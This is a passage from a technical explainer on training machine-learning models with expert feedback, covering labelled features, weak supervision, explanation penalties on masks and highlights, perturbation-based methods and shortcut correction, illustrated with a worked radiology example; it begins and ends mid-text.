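A small drop in performance after adding a constraint does not show that the expert was right. In the wildfire study, the same constraint on the weather measurements lowered *macro-F1*, a score from 0 to 1 that counts every class equally, by 0.047 when the model also had the location and by 0.347 when it didn't. With the location, the model could lose most of what it had learned from the weather and still perform almost as well. Without any constraint, its output had moved in the wrong direction in about 48% of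 the cases where a change in a weather measurement noticeably affected it.

### Labelled words and expected proportions

An expert on film reviews might know that the word "excellent" usually means a positive review without having any view on slopes or weights. Druck, Mann and McCallum (2008), in *Learning from Labeled Features using Generalized Expectation Criteria*, found a way to train on such knowledge with no labelled documents at all. The program collects all the unlabelled documents that contain the word and averages the model's predictions for them. It then compares the average with a reference distribution $\hat p$, using a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

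$$D = \sum_y \hat p(y)\,\ln\frac{\hat p(y)}{\tilde p_\theta(y)}$$

Here $\tilde p_\theta(y)$ is the model's average probability for class $y$. Suppose the expert says that 90% of reviews with "excellent" are positive, and the model's current average is 60%. The penalty is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.4)$, or about 0.23. It falls to 0.04 when the average reaches 80% and to zero at 90%, then rises to 0.14 at 99%. The model therefore has to match the expert's proportion, and it is penalized if it calls nearly every such review positive. The penalty doesn't determine which reviews make up the other 10%.

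A few dozen labelled words leave thousands of weights undetermined, so Druck and colleagues add a penalty on the square of every weight. Two weights of 1 add half as much to the penalty as a single weight of 2, so a word like "goal" gains weight if it often appears alongside the labelled word "puck". On a collection of posts from 20 newsgroups, this raised macro-F1 to 0.704, from 0.643 when only the labelled words could carry weight. But the name of someone who often writes about pucks would gain weight in the same way, and that would raise the score on a held-out test of posts from the same newsgroups.

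In the experiments, users only chose a class for each word. The program filled in the percentage, which the engineers had set at 90%, because Druck and colleagues doubted that people could estimate the proportions accurately.

They also timed three people as each labelled 100 words and then 100 documents for three tasks, such as telling baseball posts from hockey posts. Labelling words was 3.7 times faster on average, and the resulting models were 1% more accurate. In the most striking case, posts about IBM and Mac computers, one minute of labelling words gave 80% accuracy and ten minutes of labelling documents gave 77%. The order favoured the documents, because people labelled them second, when they knew the task better. However, only three people took part, and the document labels were used with a different training algorithm that gave erratic results, which may explain some of the gap.

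### Writing the statement into the data

The third option is to turn the statement into training examples, without changing the model or the loss. *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates* describes how the rule about people under 18 can be written as a small function that labels every unlabelled record of a minor as negative. Training on easily produced but imperfect labels like these is called *weak supervision*. In Snorkel, the best-known weak supervision system, experts write many such rules as short programs that can also abstain, and the system estimates how reliable each rule is from how often the rules agree.

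Converting a rule into labels can lose the information that made the rule useful. Suppose the engineer converts "Go by the opacity" into a function that labels any image with an opacity 1 and any other image −1. On more images from the same hospital, this function produces the labels the radiologist would have given, so the weights end up at (0.2, 0.4) again. But if the engineer has unlabelled images from after the scanner swap, its labels turn those into counterexamples without more work from the radiologist.

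Druck and colleagues compared the two routes using the same labelled words. For one route, they labelled each document by a vote of those words and trained an ordinary classifier on the results. This gave a macro-F1 of 0.560 on the 20 newsgroups, compared with 0.704 for the other route. On the IBM and Mac posts, the voted labels did slightly better, at 0.864 against 0.855.

#### LIMEADE

*LIMEADE* (Lee, Downey and colleagues, 2020) extended the data route to black-box models. The system shows the user which words or image patches seem to have influenced a prediction, and the user marks one as a good or bad sign. LIMEADE then finds or creates examples that contain that feature, labels them according to the advice, and retrains the model on them. It can give more weight to examples similar to the one the user was viewing, because the advice may hold only for those. For example, a computer scientist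 who wants more papers about "BERT" means the language model, but in biology papers the word often refers to a gene.

The first experiment used 20 image classifiers, such as a giraffe detector, each initially trained on one positive and one negative image. A program simulated the advice by using existing outlines of the objects to mark the right patches in positive images. Average accuracy started at 66.8%. Advice on one more pair of images raised it by 9.3 percentage points, whereas adding a labelled pair without advice raised it by 8.2. When the classifiers started with ten examples, advice added 0.6 points and labels added 0.9, so the small advantage of advice had disappeared even though the program had the exact location of each object.

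In the second experiment, 21 people each built a feed of computer science papers twice, once by rating only papers and once with the option of rating topics too. All 21 felt more in control with the topic ratings, and 17 trusted that version more. But when they rated recommendations without knowing which version had produced them, their ratings of the two versions did not differ significantly. Feeling that you have corrected a model is therefore apparently poor evidence that the correction worked. The version without topic ratings also lacked explanations, so some of the preference for the other version may have come from seeing explanations rather than from being able to respond to them.

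#### DUALIST

DUALIST, the text classifier from Settles, also turns advice into data, but in the form of counts. It uses *naive Bayes*, a simple method that estimates how likely each word is in each class by counting:

$$\theta_{jk} = \frac{m_{jk} + \text{count of word } k \text{ in class } j}{Z}$$

The number $m_{jk}$ is a made-up count that normally equals 1, so that no word has a probability of zero, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. When a user labels "inning" as a baseball word, DUALIST adds 50 to its made-up count for baseball. If the word has appeared three times in labelled baseball posts and never in hockey posts, and the two classes contain the same number of words, the user's label raises the factor by which "inning" favours baseball from 4 to about 54. The label's influence fades as labelled data accumulate, because 50 extra counts matter very little next to 5,000 real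 ones. DUALIST then classifies the unlabelled documents and counts their words too, at a tenth of the weight of words in labelled documents.

Five members of Settles's research group used the system for six minutes at a time on three tasks. In 13 of the 15 trials, labelling both words and documents gave clearly better classifiers than labelling documents alone. In one of the other two trials, the user gave 71% of his word labels to one class of web page, "course", which biased the classifier towards that class.

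The five users were all computer scientists, so Settles and Zhu (2012), in *Behavioral Factors in Interactive Training of Text Classifiers*, repeated the study with crowdworkers. On science newsgroups, but not on film reviews, people with the full system trained significantly better classifiers than those who labelled only documents. The users who did best typed in words of their own instead of only answering the program's questions. They chose to do this rather than being assigned to, so they may simply have been more knowledgeable or more motivated.

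### Hard constraints, soft constraints and statements that are mostly true

Hard and soft constraints differ most when a statement has exceptions. Suppose the radiologist's hospital now scans all kinds of patients on both machines, and the model has to predict pneumonia instead of opacity. Among patients with an opacity, 100% of those scanned on the first machine have pneumonia, as do 80% of those scanned on the second. Among patients without an opacity, 20% of those scanned on the first machine have pneumonia, and none of those scanned on the second do. The best weights are now (0.8, 0.1), so "ignore the tag" is good but imperfect advice.

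If the engineer deletes the tag, its weight stays at zero. If she instead adds $400w_2^2$ to the total squared error, the tag's weight after $n$ representative images is $0.4n/(4n + 400)$. The weight is 0.05 after 100 images, half its correct value of 0.1, and 0.099 after 10,000. With this soft constraint, the expert's advice has a lot of influence while data are scarce but can be corrected as more data arrive.

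This argues for soft constraints when the training data resemble the cases the model will face, and against them when the data don't. Using the feature improves the fit to the labels whether it reflects a real exception or a shortcut, so both have the same effect on the loss. In a hospital where the tag is spurious but helps the model with faint opacities, 10,000 more images would override the penalty just as effectively. Deleting the feature is safer if the expert is confident that it will mislead the model elsewhere, and a penalty is better if she is only reporting a tendency.

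The table goes back to the original data, where the tag and the opacity always agree, and shows the training signal each conversion produces from "Go by the opacity, not the scanner tag."

| Conversion | Weights | Opacity patient's score after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| None, labels only | (0.2, 0.4) | −0.6 |
| Delete the tag | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Divide the tag by four | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.6 |
| Add $\lambda w_2^2$ and train to the end | (1, 0) | 1 |
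| Forbid the score to fall as the opacity grows | (0.2, 0.4) | −0.6 |
| Label more images from before the swap by rule | (0.2, 0.4) | −0.6 |

The last two conversions use only the first half of the expert's sentence, "Go by the opacity", which the labels had already supplied. The second half, "not the scanner tag", contained the useful information. An engineer who uses only the first half follows the expert's instruction but changes nothing, and a held-out test from before the swap would not reveal the mistake because all six models would score perfectly on it.

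How the expert's statement is turned into a training signal also matters with real text. Settles gave the same ten words per class to DUALIST's algorithm and to generalized expectation, the method of Druck and colleagues. DUALIST's algorithm reached 70.7% accuracy on the 20 newsgroups and generalized expectation reached 49.7%, although generalized expectation often did better with more than 30 words per class. Some of these scores look suspicious. Generalized expectation got 49.9% on baseball against hockey, no better than chance, while Druck and colleagues had reported a macro-F1 of 0.915 on the same task with about 11 labelled words in total. The settings or the software may explain that difference better than the method does.

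### Language models as translators

In all these methods, someone has to put the expert's statement into mathematical form. Language models can now do part of that job. *AutoElicit* (Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi, 2024) uses one to turn a task description into a *prior* for each weight of a linear model, meaning a distribution over the values the weight is likely to have. The language model guesses a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each of 100 rewordings of the description, and *AutoElicit* combines the guesses into a mixture. A single Gaussian prior has the same effect as adding $(w-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2$ to the loss, so the expert's statement becomes a soft constraint on the weight $w$.

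Capstick and colleagues tested this by detecting urinary tract infections from sensors in the homes of 78 people with dementia. With these priors, a model needed only about 15 labels to match the best accuracy of a model with uninformative priors, and it reached that accuracy 220 days earlier in the study. They then added three sentences of expert knowledge, for example that people with an infection wake up more at night. The priors for the three features moved in the right direction, but accuracy improved only slightly, because the priors from GPT-3.5-turbo already included a positive relationship for each. Most of the benefit came from the language model's general knowledge. An expert's sentence would presumably add more when it contradicts that knowledge or goes beyond it.

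One sentence can justify several different priors. *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (2025) asks the language model for at least two sets of priors, with reasons and a critique of each. A statement can also guide the choice of data. In *Language-Induced Priors for Domain Adaptation* (2026), a model has little data of its own, so an algorithm selects which of several other sources to use. Given the sentence "The target domain has a larger mean", Gemini 3 Flash supplied starting weights that led the algorithm to the relevant source. Without the sentence, the algorithm gave every source a weight near zero.

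*Talking Trees* (Yakushev, Shutova and colleagues, 2025) has a language model build the predictor itself. GPT-5 constructs a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, by repeatedly editing it and checking it against data. When the prompt asked for monotonicity in certain features, the trees scored between 0.99 and 1.00 on an index where 1 is perfect. LightGBM, a standard program with built-in constraints, guarantees a score of 1. A prompt doesn't guarantee monotonicity even when it is worded as an absolute requirement, so somebody still has to check the tree.

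Unlike the formal constraints, a prose description can let a model use a feature that is missing from the data. Yakushev and colleagues removed blood glucose from a diabetes dataset but mentioned in the prompt that the measurement would be available later. GPT-5 included glucose in the tree without seeing any of its values, and the tree did about as well as one built with the glucose data. Monotonicity constraints can't do this because they restrict how a model uses a feature without supplying a threshold for it. The method depends on an accurate description, though, and in a separate test, deliberately wrong descriptions made the trees worse.

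Feature names can also influence a language model's predictions, even when nobody intended them as feedback. *Variable names provide priors* (2026) gave language models prediction tasks in which, as with the opacity and the tag, the examples were consistent with two possible relationships. With the correct names, the typical prediction followed the relationship the names suggested in all 25 tasks. With the names swapped, it followed the opposite relationship in all 25, and with anonymous names it showed almost no preference. A column heading can therefore act as domain-level feedback, and a wrong heading can reverse a prediction even when the data are correct.

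## Training on marked regions and highlighted words

The statements in the previous section concerned features that already had their own column or word count in the data. A chest drain on an X-ray has neither. It appears as a pale line across a few thousand pixels, in a different place on every scan, so an engineer has no single weight to penalise. But a radiologist can draw around it, and her outline becomes a *mask*, a grid the size of the image with a 1 for every pixel she considers irrelevant and a 0 everywhere else. A mask is a rationale, because it gives a reason for one example. People can also give rationales for text by highlighting words.

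Training on a mask requires a measure of how much the model's answer depends on the marked pixels, and gradient descent must be able to reduce that measure.

### Input gradients and Grad-CAM

The simplest measure is the *input gradient*, the slope of the model's output with respect to each input value. If making a pixel brighter by 0.01 raises the score by 0.003, the gradient at that pixel is 0.3. In the opacity example, where the score is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the input gradient is the pair of weights $(w_1, w_2)$ for every image, but in a neural network it differs from image to image.

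Input gradients are fast to compute, which matters because training needs new explanations at every step. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, timed them at 0.000045 seconds for a small image of a handwritten digit. LIME, a well-known alternative, took 1.54 seconds because it alters parts of the input in many random combinations and fits a simple linear model to the changes in the output.

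A single pixel means little to a person, however, so many researchers use *Grad-CAM*, which works on larger patches. A convolutional network turns an image into a stack of coarse grids, called feature maps, each of which records where some visual pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the maps $F^k$ from the last convolutional layer and computes the slope of the score $s_c$ for class $c$ with respect to every cell. The average slope over a map is that map's importance, $\alpha_k$. The heat map is the weighted sum of the maps, with negative values set to zero:

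$$M_{ij} = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k F^k_{ij}\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \operatorname*{mean}_{i,j} \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial F^k_{ij}}$$

The program then stretches this grid to the size of the original image. If one map responds to drains and the score for "collapsed lung" rises with it, the heat map will be bright around the drain.

### The "right for the right reasons" loss

Ross and colleagues' *explanation penalty* adds the input gradient to the training loss:

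$$L = L_{\text{answers}} + \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d} A_{nd}\, g_{nd}^2 + \lambda_2 \lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the usual loss for classification, which grows as the model's probability for the right class falls. The second term contains the mask $A_{nd}$, which is 1 if a person marked input $d$ of example $n$ as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The slope $g_{nd}$ is how fast the sum of the logarithms of the model's class probabilities changes with that input. The second term adds up the squares of the slopes at the marked inputs. It uses logarithms because a confident model's probabilities, which are near 0 and 1, barely change with the input, while the sum of their logarithms still does. The third term, *weight decay*, penalises the square of every weight.

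An example without a mask adds nothing to the second term, so an engineer can start with a few masks and collect more later. Ross and colleagues chose to shrink the gradients on irrelevant inputs, instead of enlarging those on relevant ones, because they could not know how large a relevant gradient should be.

They tested the loss on Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner of each image. The square's shade indicates the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. A network trained without masks got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. With masks over the squares, its test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same network reaches on ordinary digits.

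The same paper describes a method that uses a person's judgement without needing masks. It trains a model, marks the inputs with the largest gradients as irrelevant, and trains a second model that has to fit the labels some other way. After a few rounds, an expert picks the model whose explanations make sense. On Decoy MNIST, the second model already reached normal accuracy.

### How strong the penalty has to be

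In the opacity example, a mask over the scanner tag adds $\lambda w_2^2$ to the loss. Without weight decay, any positive $\lambda$ eventually gives the right weights, (1, 0). But engineers usually use weight decay, which favours the tag because its numbers are twice as large as the opacity's. A score of 1 requires a weight of 1 on the opacity or only 0.5 on the tag.

With weight decay of strength $\mu$, the average loss per image is

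$$(1 - w_1 - 2w_2)^2 + \mu(w_1^2 + w_2^2) + \lambda w_2^2$$

At the minimum, the slope with respect to each weight is zero, which gives $w_2/w_1 = 2\mu/(\lambda+\mu)$. If $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are both small, the model still fits the labels almost exactly, so $w_1 + 2w_2$ is close to 1. Together these give

$$w_1 = \frac{\lambda+\mu}{\lambda+5\mu}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{2\mu}{\lambda+5\mu}$$

When the hospital swaps its scanners, a patient with an opacity scores $w_1 - 2w_2 = (\lambda - 3\mu)/(\lambda + 5\mu)$. The model is right only if this score is positive, so $\lambda$ must exceed $3\mu$.

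| Penalty $\lambda$ | Weights $(w_1, w_2)$ | Score with the usual tag | Score with the tag reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.20, 0.40) | 1 | −0.60 |
| $\mu$ | (0.33, 0.33) | 1 | −0.33 |
| $3\mu$ | (0.50, 0.25) | 1 | 0 |
| $10\mu$ | (0.73, 0.13) | 1 | 0.47 |
| $100\mu$ | (0.96, 0.02) | 1 | 0.92 |

A penalty equal to the weight decay halves the ratio of the tag's weight to the opacity's, but the model is still wrong about every patient after the swap. A stronger shortcut requires a much stronger penalty. If the tag's numbers were $r$ times as large as the opacity's, the threshold would be $(r^2-1)\mu$, or $99\mu$ for a tag ten times as large. Having masks for only some of the images also weakens the penalty. If the radiologist marks one image in twenty, the average penalty is $\lambda w_2^2/20$ and the threshold rises from $3\mu$ to $60\mu$.

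All five models in the table score perfectly on a held-out test from before the swap, so an engineer who tunes $\lambda$ on such a test has no reason to raise it. Ross and colleagues warn against tuning it that way and recommend increasing $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms of the loss are about equally large, which in most of their experiments meant a value of 1,000. A value ten times too large or too small made little difference, but with a far larger value the network failed to learn from the labels and did no better than guessing.

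They also saw the effect of marking only a few images in an experiment on small coloured images that two rules classify equally well. They had to mark about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, to switch the network from one rule to the other, but 50 were enough when every training batch included marked images.

### Correcting a model through its explanations

Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, proposed a loop called *explanatory interactive learning* to help people notice shortcuts, which they must do before they can mark them. The program picks an unlabelled example, predicts its label and shows a person the prediction and an explanation of it. If the prediction is wrong, the person supplies the right label. If the prediction is right but the explanation highlights something irrelevant, the person marks the irrelevant part. The program retrains on the correction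 and picks another example.

Their version of the loop, CAIPI, gets its explanations from LIME and turns each mark into extra training data by copying the example, randomising the marked part and keeping the label. They tested this on pictures of clothing with decoy squares in the corners. A network trained without corrections got 48% of the test pictures right. Adding one altered copy of each training picture raised this to 82%, and adding three raised it to 85%, about the same as with the gradient penalty. These figures are probably close to the best case, since a program did the marking in place of a person and marked every decoy perfectly.

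Corrections also work only if the model can respond to them. In another experiment, again with two rules that fit the data equally well, corrections hardly affected a linear classifier trained with a penalty on squared weights, because this penalty tends to spread weight over both rules. A classifier trained to have few non-zero weights moved clearly towards whichever rule the corrections supported.

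In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020), Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues applied the idea to a real problem, telling healthy sugar beet leaves from ones infected with a fungus. They placed discs of leaf on agar, a nutrient jelly, and photographed them with a hyperspectral camera, which records many wavelengths instead of just red, green and blue. A network reached 99% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two classes). This was suspicious because only about half of the infected samples had visible spots. Grad-CAM showed that the network recognised infected samples by the agar, which reflected light differently in the two groups.

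A plant physiologist examined the heat maps and decided that the background was always a wrong reason for a prediction. This feedback was domain-level, but the researchers applied it through a separate mask for each image. They retrained the network with a version of Ross and colleagues' loss that penalises gradients at the last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels. Accuracy on the laboratory's images fell from 99% to 95%, and the heat maps now highlighted the leaf spots.

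The laboratory's test images had the same telltale agar, so the lower score doesn't show whether the correction worked. Schramowski and colleagues had no images without agar, so they painted over the background in the test images. The correction raised accuracy from 81% to 87% when they used the background's average colour, and from 50%, no better than guessing, to 82% when they used the whole image's average colour. The size of the benefit therefore depended heavily on an arbitrary choice of colour. With ordinary colour photographs of the same leaves, no setting they tried made the network ignore the background completely. The corrected hyperspectral network relied mainly on wavelengths that a colour camera doesn't record, so the colour network probably had too little other information to use.

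### Marking what to ignore or what to use

A person can mark the part of an image that a model should ignore or the part that it should use. In *Impact of Feedback Type on Explanatory Interactive Learning*, Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee (2022) compared these two kinds of feedback on clothing pictures with decoy squares, using a penalty on Grad-CAM heat maps. The decoy could be in any corner in one version of the data, and was always in the same place for a given class in the other. They measured how well the heat map matched the outline of the garment with the *Dice score*, which is 0 for no overlap and 1 for a perfect match.

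| | No marks | Garment marked | Decoy marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the garment, random corners | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Overlap with the garment, fixed place per class | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Accuracy, random corners | 87.65% | 85.20% | 85.53% |
| Accuracy, fixed place per class | 88.00% | 84.50% | 86.21% |

Marking the decoy worked better than marking the garment on both measures, and a small square is also quicker to outline than a coat. But both kinds of mark made the classifier slightly less accurate than no marks. Hagos and colleagues consider the better heat maps worth the loss of accuracy. That seems generous, because their uncorrected network already scored about 88%, which left little to correct. Teso and Kersting's uncorrected network had scored 48% on decoy pictures of the same type. The experiment therefore provides more evidence about heat maps than about removing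 shortcuts.

### Highlighted words

In text, a mark is usually a highlighted word or phrase that supports the label, such as "horrible" in a negative film review. In *Practical Benefits of Feature Feedback Under Distribution Shift*, Katakkar, Yoo and colleagues (2021) trained models on 1,200 film reviews with such highlights and tested them on new film reviews and other kinds of text. They compared two ways of using the highlights. In the first, a single network learns to predict both the label and the highlighted words. In the second, one model learns to extract the important words, and another predicts the label from those words alone.

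They repeated the comparison on *natural language inference*, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. The table gives their results for ELECTRA, a pretrained language model. The scores are accuracy for sentiment and F1, a related measure, for inference.

| Test | Labels only | Label and highlights predicted together | Label predicted from extracted words |
|---|---|---|---|
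| Film reviews (held-out) | 93.2 | 91.8 | 93.1 |
| Amazon reviews | 72.8 | 75.5 | 84.2 |
| Yelp reviews | 79.0 | 84.6 | 94.7 |
| Tweets | 67.5 | 72.5 | 66.7 |
| Inference (held-out) | 96.0 | 95.0 | 85.4 |
| Inference, other sources | 86.5 | 81.9 | 77.1 |

The highlights raised the score on Yelp by up to 15.7 points but didn't appear to help on the held-out film reviews, so an engineer who looked only at the held-out test would have had little reason to keep collecting them. With BERT, an older language model, the held-out score did rise by about four points. The benefit didn't require many highlights. With a quarter of the reviews highlighted, the joint method scored 79.0% on Amazon and 84.5% on Yelp.

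For inference, highlights gave no reliable benefit and often did harm. Katakkar and colleagues suggest this is because annotators had highlighted 80% of the different words in the inference data at least once, compared with only 21% in the film reviews. "Horrible" means much the same in every review, but "outdoors" supports an implication if the other sentence mentions a park and a contradiction if it mentions a kitchen. A model learns almost nothing from a highlight on such a word that it can apply to other pairs of sentences.

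This explanation is plausible but may be incomplete, because the training method also matters. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) reviews work that trains language models to put more attention on highlighted words, which means giving those words more weight when combining them with others. One 2022 study in that review improved inference on both held-out and shifted tests, while others found no dependable gain outside the training domain. Newer language models can also train on reasons written out in sentences. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) found that written reasons brought considerable gains on some difficult tasks, but helped less on simpler ones or even distracted the model.

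### When only the explanation improves

An explanation penalty directly rewards a good-looking explanation, in the hope that the model's behaviour will also change. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (*Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, 2026) tested whether it does by placing pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and adding a shortcut: a coloured patch in the corner, a background that matched the class, or a colour cast over the whole image. They then measured accuracy on images where the shortcut was random.

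Two of their methods train the network's explanations directly. One penalises gradients outside the garment, as Ross and colleagues did, and the other matches the gradient map to the garment's outline. These methods raised the share of the heat map that fell on the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Another method uses the same outlines to cut out the garment, and adds the cut-out pictures to the training data. It improved the heat maps less but raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. It worked best on patches and backgrounds, which an outline can separate from the garment, and less well on the colour cast, which covers the garment too. Results were similar overall for a *vision transformer*, a more recent kind of image model, but there was less room for improvement.

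If anything, the comparison favored the explanation penalties, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose each method's strength by its accuracy on images with random shortcuts. They also checked the heat maps with six explanation methods. The improvement was clearest in methods based on gradients, which the penalty had targeted, and weaker in methods that hide or alter parts of the image, such as LIME. A heat map from the method used in training is therefore poor evidence that a correction has worked. A better check, which Dembinsky and colleagues used, is to compare the network's accuracy on images showing only the garment with its accuracy on images showing only the shortcut.

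Good heat maps can still persuade people. Teso and Kersting showed 17 students a simulated program learning to classify simple patterns. The sessions had the same predictions but different explanations. Without explanations, 35% of the students believed that the program had learned the right rule. The share was 65% with explanations that settled on the right rule and 12% with explanations that didn't. Schramowski and colleagues found a similar pattern with 106 people. Judging a model by its explanations is sensible if they are accurate, but after training with an explanation penalty, a user may see a heat map that highlights the lungs and trust a model that still relies on the drain.

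### Shortcuts that the gradient misses

A gradient explanation can suggest that a model ignores a feature when its answers depend on it, because a gradient describes the model only in a small neighbourhood of each example. Suppose that a network ignores the opacity and computes $\tanh(5x_2)$, an S-shaped curve that climbs from −1 to 1 as the tag passes zero. All training images have a tag of 2 or −2, where the curve is almost level. The gradient there is about 0.00000004, so the explanation penalty is negligible even with $\lambda = 1{,}000$, although changing the tag's sign reverses every answer.

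Weight decay discourages such steep curves. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) proves, for a simpler class of models, that a gradient penalty controls the shortcut everywhere only if the model is very smooth. But weight decay smooths the response to all features, including those the model needs. Heo and colleagues saw this on images with a digit in one half and a decoy in the other. The penalty reduced the typical gradient on the decoy to 0.0023, but the gradient on the digit was only about four times as large.

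They propose changing the marked pixels instead of penalising their gradients. The mask then specifies which parts of the image can vary without affecting the right answer, and training minimises

$$\sum_n \ell\big(f(x_n), y_n\big) + \alpha \max_{|\epsilon| \le \kappa} \ell\big(f(x_n + \epsilon \odot m_n), y_n\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the ordinary loss for one example, $m_n$ is the mask, and $\epsilon$ changes each marked pixel by at most $\kappa$. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel, so unmarked pixels stay the same. The second term is the loss under the change that increases it most. For most networks, that change is too hard to find exactly, so the program searches for one that greatly increases the loss or calculates an upper limit on the loss.

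For a linear model, this idea is close to the gradient penalty. If an engineer adds random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to the tag, the expected squared error grows by $\sigma^2w_2^2$, which is the explanation penalty with $\lambda = \sigma^2$. The two methods differ for the S-shaped curve, where the changes to the tag have to be large enough to move it past zero. Noise with a standard deviation of 3 does this to a quarter of the tags, and the network then gives the wrong answer and the loss is large. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 almost never does.

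The table shows accuracy on the lowest-scoring group of test images, such as non-cancerous skin lesions without a coloured patch. The patch is a real shortcut in the skin images, because about half of the non-cancerous ones in the collection have one. The leaf images come from the sugar beet problem, and their backgrounds are painted over in the test.

| Training | Digits with decoys | Leaves | Skin lesions |
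|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| Perturbations | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Both | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |

Perturbations beat the gradient penalty on all three. But they need to cover every combination of marked pixels, and there are a great many when half the image is marked. Heo and colleagues prove this in a simple case. Suppose $D$ irrelevant features each reveal the answer exactly, while the one relevant feature has noise of variance $1/K$. After training with random perturbations, the relevant feature gets a weight of $K/(K+D)$. With $K = 10$, that is 0.5 for ten irrelevant features and 0.1 for ninety. This explains why the combination did so much better on the digits, where half of each image was a decoy.

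For the skin images, the averages don't show that accuracy on cancers fell. The gradient penalty raised accuracy on non-cancerous lesions without a patch from 55.9% to 67.1%, but lowered accuracy on cancers from 79.6% to 63.2%. With both methods together, accuracy on cancers was 70.4%, still well below that of the uncorrected model. A clinic might reasonably prefer the uncorrected model despite its shortcut, at least if its patients were like those in the test.

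Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, returned to gradients but penalised the largest gradient the program can find while varying the marked pixels. On the S-shaped curve, a search that varies the tag by up to 2 reaches zero, where the slope is 5, so the penalty is no longer negligible. On their version of the decoy digits, worst-group accuracy was 85.4% with the original penalty and 94.7% with the strictest form of the new one. With that form, accuracy fell only slightly when just 20% of the training images had masks.

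They also tested BERT on film reviews with artificial decoy words. Worst-group accuracy was 0.1% with labels only, 64.7% with the original penalty and 83.0% with the new one. The last two figures had standard deviations of about 20 and 12 points across runs, so the ranking of the two penalties is less certain than the averages suggest. Both still did far better than labels alone.

### Marks made by other models

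All these methods need somebody to draw the marks, and programs now do part of that work. Heo and colleagues describe Salient ImageNet, which extends people's judgements about irrelevant regions to 52,521 photographs by mapping where individual neurons in a network respond. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses maps of what influenced each prediction to steer vision transformers away from spurious cues. It argues that models trained on images and text are quickly removing the need for hand-drawn masks.

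Outlining a lung is easier than knowing why an answer is good, though. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) studied language models that judge other models' answers and compared their reasons with those of human judges. Models could reach the same verdict as people for the wrong reasons, and even the strongest model's reasons were less than 40% consistent with the human ones. Adding human reasons to the judges' training significantly improved them. An engineer might therefore let a model outline every lung, but a radiologist should still decide what the diagnosis should depend on.

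## Correcting a learned shortcut with counterexamples or with a sentence

A radiologist who notices that a model relies on the scanner tag instead of the opacity can correct it by supplying a counterexample or by naming the tag as something to ignore. In the opacity example, both corrections lead to the same model. An image with an opacity and a reversed tag has features (1, −2) and label 1, so it adds the equation $w_1 - 2w_2 = 1$. The ordinary images require $w_1 + 2w_2 = 1$, and only the weights (1, 0) satisfy both equations. Deleting the tag also gave these weights.

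The radiologist can name the tag only if she knows it is the problem. She can label a counterexample correctly without noticing the tag, but this corrects the shortcut only if a counterexample exists and has enough weight in training.

### How many counterexamples it takes

Suppose that one image in 1,000 is a counterexample and training has already reached the weights (0.2, 0.4). The counterexample scores −0.6, which is 1.6 below its label. After one update on it with a learning rate of 0.1, the ordinary images pull the weights back to the line of solutions that fit them, and the counterexample's score ends up at −0.09. A second pass through the data raises it to 0.26, which has the correct sign. A single counterexample is therefore enough to correct the shortcut if training continues long enough and nothing cancels the correction.

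Weight decay does pull the other way. Once the model fits the ordinary images, its error on the counterexample is $4w_2$, so a share $q$ of counterexamples adds this much to the average loss:

$$q\,(4w_2)^2 = 16q\,w_2^2$$

This is an explanation penalty on the tag with $\lambda = 16q$. Such a penalty had to exceed three times the weight decay $\mu$ before the model classified patients correctly after the scanner swap, so $q$ has to exceed $3\mu/16$. If $\mu$ is 0.01, one counterexample in 1,000 is too few and two are barely enough. The engineer can also count the single counterexample a hundred times, which raises the equivalent penalty from 0.016 to about 1.5.

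A handful of examples can also fail to correct a shortcut in real networks. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) describes an image classifier that had learned to use a planted pattern. It scored 94.4% on clean images and 100% on images with the pattern, a gap of 5.6 points. After fine-tuning on 10 cleaned examples, it scored 88.2% and 99.7%, a gap of 11.5 points. With 20 examples, the gap was still 10.7 points. The network may have adapted to the few images used for fine-tuning while still relying on the pattern.

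### Group annotations and Clarify

An engineer has to find counterexamples before giving them more weight in training. The standard way is to collect *group annotations*, which are second labels that record the spurious feature in each image. In Waterbirds, a popular test set, the task is to tell water birds from land birds, and most birds appear against a matching background. Labelling the backgrounds as well divides the images into four groups, including the rare water birds on land. Group DRO then concentrates training on whichever group has the highest loss, while deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the network's last layer on data that balance the groups. Both methods require someone to identify the shortcut and label it in each image.

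Lee, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Clarify*, replaced the second set of labels with a short phrase. Their program shows a person the images of one class that the model got right beside those it got wrong, and asks what the wrong ones have in common. The person might type "forest". CLIP, the model trained on captioned images, measures how well the phrase matches each image, and a threshold divides the class into images that match and images that don't. The program shows how well this division separates the model's errors from its correct answers, so the person can try other phrases. It then applies the chosen phrase to the training images and retrains the last layer to minimise

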